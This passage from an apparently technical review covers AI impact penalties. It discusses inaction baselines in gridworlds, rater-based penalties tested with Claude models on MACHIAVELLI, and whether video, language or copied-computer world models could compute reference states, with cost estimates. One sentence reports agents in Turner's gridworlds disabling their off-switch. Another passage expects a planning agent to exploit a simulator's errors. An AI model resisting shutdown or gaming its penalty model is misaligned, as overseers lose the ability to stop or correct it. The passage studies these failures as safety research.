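More recent methods have mostly kept the idea of comparing an action's value with the value of a default action. Haibo Tong and colleagues use it in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, from 2025. Their agent's "imagination" consists of random reward functions, not simulated events. It learns the value of each imagined reward from its real moves, then pays a penalty only when an action lowers these values compared with doing nothing:

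$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\min\big(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|.$$

A second term rewards the agent for improving someone else's position. The agent evaluates the other person's state with its own learned values, as if it were in their place. This works even if their tasks differ, because the imagined rewards aren't specific to any task.

The researchers tested the agent in six small gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. In the simplest level, a vat blocks the short route to the goal. Only 3.8 per cent of vats survived without the penalty, compared with 99.5 per cent with it. When a person was trapped in the vat, the agent with no extra terms rescued them in 98.7 per cent of episodes because it smashed the vat on its way to the goal. The penalty alone reduced the rescue rate to 0.3 per cent, while both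 terms together raised it to 99.8 per cent.

Rescues almost disappear because the reference state is inaction. The person would have stayed in the vat without the agent, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving them there but does incur one for breaking the vat. A perfect simulation of inaction would produce the same incentive.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a related objection, that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. It proposes limiting harm to the recipient first and letting the agent pursue its objective only within that limit. The second term in the vat experiments partly answers this objection because it measures the world's value from another person's position, but it assumes that the person's abilities resemble the agent's.

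Tong and colleagues also changed how the agent learns its values, in a way that could cause trouble outside their gridworlds. Their update keeps the larger of the old estimate and the new one:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big[Q_i(s,a),\;R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\Big].$$

The estimate can rise but never fall, which does no harm if every action has a fixed result. But suppose a push breaks a vase half the time. The first time the vase survives, the agent records the push as safe, and later breakages will not lower the estimate. The penalty for pushing the vase would then be close to zero.

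Counting only losses also has a known drawback. In Turner's gridworlds, an agent that counted only losses disabled its off-switch, even when it used rollouts and had a perfect model. The vat levels don't test for this because they contain no off-switch. Their designers acknowledge that the levels are too simple.

### Raters in place of learned values

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, remove the learned action values too. They replace each $Q_i$ with a score $q_i$ from any rater, such as a small language model, and penalise an action by

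$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0(s))\big|,$$

where $a_0(s)$ is a cautious default action for that state. The agent needs neither a simulator nor any training on auxiliary rewards, because the raters judge the options directly.

They also adjust the penalty weight while the agent is running. If $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, then

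$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level when one step in ten causes a violation.

One test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games don't include a no-op action, so the default was the action with the fewest predicted violations. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

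| Tolerated violation rate | Measured violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the 15 per cent setting, the agent cut violations by about two fifths without losing reward. Overman and Bayati also found that the measured rate stayed close to the target in a software-engineering test.

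They prove that the average harm up to step $t$ is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If $\bar\lambda$ were 0.8 and the weight started at 0, the extra term would be 0.09 after 100 steps. A target of 5 per cent would then guarantee only that the rate stays below 14 per cent. The guarantee becomes tight over longer runs, but Overman and Bayati say that it doesn't suit very rare catastrophes.

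This default is the safest available choice rather than what would have happened without the agent, so it avoids the crashed car and the dropped patient that can follow from inaction. But with this default, the penalty no longer separates the agent's effects from other people's. The zero in the last row of the table is by construction, because the detector that counts violations also picks the default.

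The method also depends on detecting harm after it happens, since $\lambda$ rises only when $\ell_t$ does. A broken vase is easy to detect, but when nobody recognises a side effect, $\lambda$ falls as if the step had caused no harm. The raters can miss the same side effects. If they all give a harmful action the same scores as the default, $\Delta$ is zero, and no value of $\lambda$ will stop the agent from taking it.

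## Whether large learned world models make the computation usable

An agent that learns the value of inaction doesn't have to simulate inaction, but it can't use the initial inaction reference or account for many delayed effects. A good enough simulator would let it do both. Researchers have recently built models that simulate whole video games, rooms and websites. These models would make the original computation usable if their errors were small enough that the agent still ranked its actions correctly, and if the agent had enough compute to run them.

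Let $d_a$ and $d_b$ be the true deviations of two actions that earn the same task reward, and let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the errors that the model adds to them. The agent is sure to rank the actions correctly if

$$|e_a-e_b|<|d_a-d_b|.$$

Whether a model is usable can depend on the choice the agent faces. In the room with ten objects, the model that leaves out the person passes this test when the agent chooses whether to break the vase, because it adds the same error to both options. It fails when the agent chooses whether to stop the person, because the error adds a penalty to only one option even though both have the same true deviation.

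### Latent-state models

A latent-state model compresses each observation into a set of numbers and predicts the next set, so it doesn't have to draw an image at every step. The Dreamer agents practise their tasks inside such models. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* introduces Dreamer 4, which has two billion parameters and learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. On one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, it generates 21 frames a second, slightly faster than the game's 20.

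To test Dreamer 4, a human player attempted 16 tasks inside the simulated game, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4, five in a rival model, Oasis, and none in another, Lucid-v1. Oasis failed at building because it filled the world with large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. If a model with this fault computed the inaction reference, the reference might contain a finished wall, and the agent would be penalized because the real site was still empty.

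A world model that knows the agent's task might also predict that the task gets done whatever the agent does. To prevent this, Dreamer 4 keeps task information from directly influencing the world model's predictions. It also trains the model on ordinary play, without the extra recordings selected because the player succeeded. Both precautions would help an inaction rollout, where the model should predict that the task gets done only if someone else does it.

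A designer would still have to choose the right input for the no-op. In Dreamer 4, doing nothing means releasing every key and keeping the mouse still. A rollout with blank action inputs would instead show what players typically do next, because the model learned to associate a blank with video whose actions nobody had recorded.

The model's memory limits how long a simulation can stay consistent. Dreamer 4 has a context of 9.6 seconds, six times as long as that of Oasis but still short for a reference state. At 20 frames a second, a 50-step rollout lasts 2.5 seconds and fits easily. A parallel copy of a 1,000-step episode lasts 50 seconds, so the starting state would drop out of the context long before the end. Long rollouts have the same problem, since covering 99 per cent of the discounted weight takes about 1,530 steps, or 77 seconds, at the discount factor of 0.997 that Dreamer 4 uses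 in training.

Within its memory, the model seems accurate enough to distinguish a broken block from a whole one. But items in the player's inventory sometimes change over time, and a deviation measure that included them would wrongly count these changes as impact. The 16 tasks also require the player to act, so they provide little evidence about what the simulated animals and fires do while the player stands still.

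Dreamer 4 does predict the value of each state for 20 different tasks, and attainable utility needs such predictions. A designer could compare these values at the end of two rollouts without drawing any images. But the values reflect what this particular agent can achieve. It makes a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of hour-long episodes but finds diamonds in only 0.7 per cent. Its estimated value for diamonds is therefore probably close to zero almost everywhere, and destroying all the diamonds nearby would barely change it.

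### From frames per second to hours

The procedures counted earlier need between 20,000 and 2.02 million model predictions for an episode of 1,000 steps. We can convert these counts into hours using a model's speed in frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that Genie 3, an interactive video model from Google's AI laboratory, runs at 24 frames per second. The table assumes that each agent step takes one frame.

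| Procedure for one episode | Frames | At 24 a second | At 21 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copy, 20 samples | 20,000 | 14 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50-step rollouts, one sample, reusing old rollouts | 51,050 | 35 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 50-step rollouts, 20 samples | 2,020,000 | 23 hours | 27 hours |

The Dreamer 4 figures are hours on one H100. At an illustrative rental price of 3 dollars an hour, the computation in the last row costs about 80 dollars per episode. A million training steps would take about 26,700 processor-hours and cost 80,000 dollars, while the parallel copy would take about 265 hours and cost 800 dollars. Turner and colleagues' penalised SafeLife agents needed 8 GPU-hours for a whole training run, including computing the penalty.

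These figures could be too high, because the measured speed is for a single simulation, and a processor running many at once usually produces more frames in total. They could also be far too low. An agent that makes one decision a second would need 24 frames per step, so the 23 hours at Genie 3's speed would become 23 days. Interactive video models also often need many processors to run one scene in real time, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, so an hour of simulation may use many processor-hours.

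An agent that needs the penalty before it acts has to wait for the simulation. With five actions, 20 samples per action and 50-step rollouts, it could wait about two seconds per decision if it ran all 100 simulations in parallel, which means generating 100 video streams at once. That delay might be acceptable for a robot sorting parcels, but not for one catching a falling cup.

### The optimistic case for interactive video models

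An interactive video model generates each new image from earlier images and the user's controls. In its announcement of Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) showed different futures branching from the same starting frame and proposed using them to train agents. Computing an inaction reference requires the same kind of branching, with the no-op as the alternative action.

These models have improved quickly. Genie 2 kept a scene consistent for up to a minute. Genie 3 does so for several minutes and remembers specific changes for up to one minute, according to Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*. Genie 4, announced in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. It also simulates people who move naturally and hold conversations. Google opened it to subscribers of its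 most expensive AI plan in November, according to Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026).

Other groups report much longer simulations. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) presents an hour-long simulation that keeps its scene structure and image quality, and *LongForcing* (2026) includes simulations of up to 24 hours.

An impact penalty also requires less of these models than a game does. Genie 3 supports only a few kinds of action, but if both branches contain only inaction after the agent's move, the model only has to simulate the no-op. Any of these models stays consistent for much longer than a stepwise rollout of a few seconds. The simulated image can also be imperfect, as long as it shows whether the vase is whole.

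### Why a convincing scene may still be the wrong reference

Both papers describe their longest simulations as qualitative stress tests, which show that the scene still looks coherent after an hour or a day. This is evidence of stability, but a reference state has to match what would have happened in this particular room. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that simulations can look convincing while violating the real dynamics. Another survey, *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), still treated consistency over hours as an open problem in June 2026, because objects disappear and scenes drift. The hour-long and day-long simulations appeared later, but they don't settle whether simulated objects behave as real ones would.

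Even a small rate of vanishing objects can produce a large penalty for a harmless action. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that objects in Genie 4 can abruptly change or vanish. Suppose each of ten objects has a 5 per cent chance of vanishing during a rollout, independently in the two branches. The branches would then differ in $10\times2\times0.05\times0.95=0.95$ objects on average. If an agent were penalized for every difference, its average penalty for a harmless action would be almost as large as the penalty for a broken vase alone. It would receive no penalty for doing nothing if both branches were then identical.

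The two branches also have to share everything the agent didn't affect. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls this the same-world constraint. A video model may put a person behind the door in one branch and leave the room empty in the other. Both videos could look natural, but comparing them would penalize the agent for the person's absence.

The designer also has to start the simulation in the real room at the branch point, but Google DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 3 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. The simulation could therefore contain errors from the start, such as a chair in the wrong place. Google DeepMind also lists interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved research problem.

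Most video models also predict a view rather than a complete state. If the real robot is looking at the kitchen but would otherwise have stayed in the hall, the real and predicted images would differ almost everywhere, even if the house was unchanged. To compare the real house with the predicted one, the designer would have to move the simulated camera through every room without letting the simulated robot touch anything, and the model would have to keep track of what had happened in rooms the camera had not yet reached.

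### Events that stop when the camera turns away

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a simulated world keeps running without the agent. The paper tested 23 video models by giving them a starting scene and a description of an event, such as a cat jumping from the floor onto a bed. The camera was meant to turn away while the event took place and then turn back. If the simulated world had kept running, the cat would be on the bed. The models often showed the object as it had been when the camera turned away.

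For an impact penalty, this failure is close to the model that predicts no change, and it creates the same incentive to interfere.

Lu and colleagues could judge only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos, because many models kept the object in view or failed to bring it back in a recognisable form. They scored these videos by asking another AI model yes-or-no questions about the outcome and averaging the probability it gave to the correct answers. The three models that most often brought the object back scored between 0.62 and 0.66 on whether it had changed as it should. Increasing one model from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters lowered its score from 0.66 to 0.62, so larger models don't necessarily do better.

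In-place changes were harder than movements. The model Gen3C scored 0.711 when an object had moved and 0.559 when it had changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over. A vase breaking where it stands is also an in-place change.

Gen3C scored 0.640 on the object's state after the camera returned, but only 0.558 on its state while the object was in view. The two averages cover different sets of videos, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model has trouble showing events correctly even when they are in view, not only after the camera has turned away.

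*World Observer* (2026) objects that an AI judge can rate whether an object's return looks natural but can't verify where the object really went. The objection is fair for the precision of the scores, but it applies less to a cat that should be on a bed. Lu and colleagues also checked their measurements against 2,547 human verdicts. The Genie models weren't among the 23 models tested, so they may do better.

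An inaction reference would be harder than this test in one respect. The models received a description of the event, so they only had to simulate it. For an inaction reference, a model would have to predict for itself what a person would have done if the robot had stayed in the hall, because nobody could supply that description.

Several groups are trying to make world models continue simulating what is outside the camera's view. *LiveWorld* (2026) keeps a fixed three-dimensional background and separately updates the moving things outside the view. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it brought the object back in 39.6 per cent of videos but scored only 0.600 on the object's state. *World Observer* generates a panoramic video alongside the camera's view, so that fewer events happen out of sight.

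*Programmable World Model* (2026) stores the state in a separate program and uses the video model only to draw it. This design would suit a reference state best, because the designer could read every object's position directly, without using the pictures. But someone would have to write rules for how the real room changes, including what the people in it do.

### Language models of websites and groups of people

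A language model can predict the next state of a website, a program or a group of people as text. The text can list the facts that a deviation measure needs, such as which files exist or who has signed a contract. In earlier measurements on simple text games, a single prediction was accurate 73 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its training.

The results of inaction are easy to predict for a website that changes only when someone clicks, but harder to predict in a social setting, where they depend entirely on what other people do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) studies language models in such settings, including a game in which several players give orders to pieces on a board. The models simulated situations outside the recorded games poorly. Their errors accumulated, and they wrongly predicted the effects of actions that nobody had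 taken. An agent that has worked all day needs this kind of prediction to estimate what would have happened if it had stayed idle.

Models with extra training on the game did much better when they also received the other players' actions. A designer could give the model people's actual actions, but this works only if they would have acted the same way without the agent. It would fail, for example, with a colleague who spent the afternoon correcting the agent's mistakes.

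An agent in the game also used the language model to plan. When the model lacked the other players' actions, it overestimated how well the agent's plans would work in the real game. Letting the agent compare more options raised the predicted gain but not the real one. An agent that compared predicted penalties would probably exploit the model's errors in the same way.

Speed depends on the model and on how much text describes each state, but each step usually covers a click or a command rather than a frame. A 50-step task with 10-step rollouts and 20 samples would need 21,000 predictions. At an assumed two seconds each, they would take nearly 12 hours one after another, or 35 minutes if all 20 samples ran at once.

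The designer then has to compare the two futures, which is harder on the open web than in a board game. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) found that removing the action a web agent had chosen sent it down a different path within one step. It notes that existing counterfactual methods assume a known set of states and comparable paths. On the open web, two paths may share few pages, and most differences between their pages don't matter to anyone.

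### Copying a computer instead of predicting it

If the agent works on a computer, the designer often doesn't need a learned model, because the environment itself can run without the agent:

1. Pause the computer and copy its files, memory and running programs.
2. Let the agent act on the original.
3. Let the copy run without the agent.
4. Compare the two, for example by listing the files and database entries that differ.

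For the initial inaction reference, the designer makes one copy at the start and keeps it running alongside the original. The stepwise reference needs a new copy before each action. Neither accumulates a learned model's prediction errors, because each copy runs the same programs as the original.

The copy has to include everything the programs depend on. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python program that uses a database. If the designer copies only the database, the program works with outdated information about it, and if the designer copies only the program, changes made by one version affect the other.

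Engineers have built tools for this because software agents need to try several options and undo mistakes. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) copies a running container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs), including its memory and network state. The copy and the original share data until one changes it, which avoids copying everything at the start. The tool needs no special permissions or changes to the operating system's core.

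Copying a machine's state is far faster than generating video. *DeltaBox* (2026) lists 0.2 to 2 seconds to save the state of Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine, and 0.12 to 0.7 seconds to restore it. Doing both before each of 1,000 actions would take between 5 and 45 minutes. In preliminary measurements, *Agentic Data Environments* reports 11.21 seconds to save a two-gigabyte container, or about three hours for 1,000 actions. Saving only the files took 0.066 seconds, or about a minute for 1,000 actions, but this leaves out the running programs.

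These times don't include the rollouts. If the agent has changed the settings of a nightly backup, the designer may have to run both versions until the next backup to see the effect, unless the software lets the designer move the clock forward.

If a program keeps a sequence of pseudo-random numbers in memory, a copy of it will continue with the same sequence. This gives the same-luck counterfactual that is hard to get in a physical room, but only until the two versions use the numbers in a different order. Small differences in timing can also make them diverge, so the reference is only nearly exact.

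### Where copying stops

Suppose an agent manages orders for an online shop. The designer can copy the shop's server but not the payment company, the courier or the customers. If the copy stays connected to the internet, its ordinary programs may charge customers a second time. If the designer disconnects it, the payments fail and the reference state contains unpaid orders that inaction would not have caused. The agent would then be penalized because the real orders were paid.

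*Planarian* (2026) extends this limit. It saves the affected state of remote services along with the local files and programs, even if the service has no function for doing so, and can start a new branch from the saved state. This would help with an account or a remote database that belongs to the agent's owner, but it wouldn't duplicate the customers who use the service.

The designer could record the customers' messages and replay them to the copy. This works for a customer who would have written anyway but not for one who wrote to complain about something the agent did. The recording would also lack messages from customers who would have written if the agent hadn't already dealt with their problem.

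Many of the most important side effects lie beyond this limit. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts a software action as having a side effect if, compared with a no-op, it changes designated outside conditions in a way the agent can't freely and immediately reverse. Its examples include financial ledgers, messages to third parties, legal commitments and security permissions. A designer can copy a server's permissions, but can't copy a supplier who has read an email and started work.

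One compromise would be to run an exact copy of the server and use a language model only to predict what the customers do. Prediction errors would then enter only through the customers' behaviour. Language models are weakest at predicting this behaviour, but the designer would at least know which parts of the reference state to distrust.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have used a large learned world model to compute an inaction reference for an impact penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* comes closest, but it compares actions with inaction using learned values in small gridworlds.

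Other researchers have used learned models to compute alternative futures for different purposes. *Look Back* uses these futures to judge how good an action was. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) extends an earlier Dreamer model to explain an agent's behaviour. The user names an action they expected, and a second model works backwards from that action to show what the world would have had to look like for the agent to choose it.

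*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) simulates several possible sequences of actions from the same history. It uses these simulations only during training, to teach the model to distinguish the consequences of different actions.

*WhatIf* (2026) comes closer to the required computation. It predicts what would have happened if a robot handling objects had taken a different action, and it uses the observed outcome to correct that prediction, as *Counterfactual World Models* does. If the different action were the no-op, the result would be a stepwise inaction reference.

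*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model that controls equipment. The method can rerun the language model with matching random numbers to find what it would have done under a different instruction. But the method has only an approximate model of how the equipment would have responded, and an impact penalty depends on that response.

A designer could run a first experiment without training an agent. They could place a fixed camera in a room where people come and go, give a video model the first few seconds of each recording, and let it simulate the next minute under the no-op. The camera, like an idle agent, takes no action, so any difference between the objects in the recording and those in the simulation would be an error in the reference. Sundar and colleagues' six-second test checked only the camera's motion. At 24 frames a second,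 a thousand one-minute simulations would take about 17 hours, less than the 23 hours that the slowest procedure takes for a single episode.
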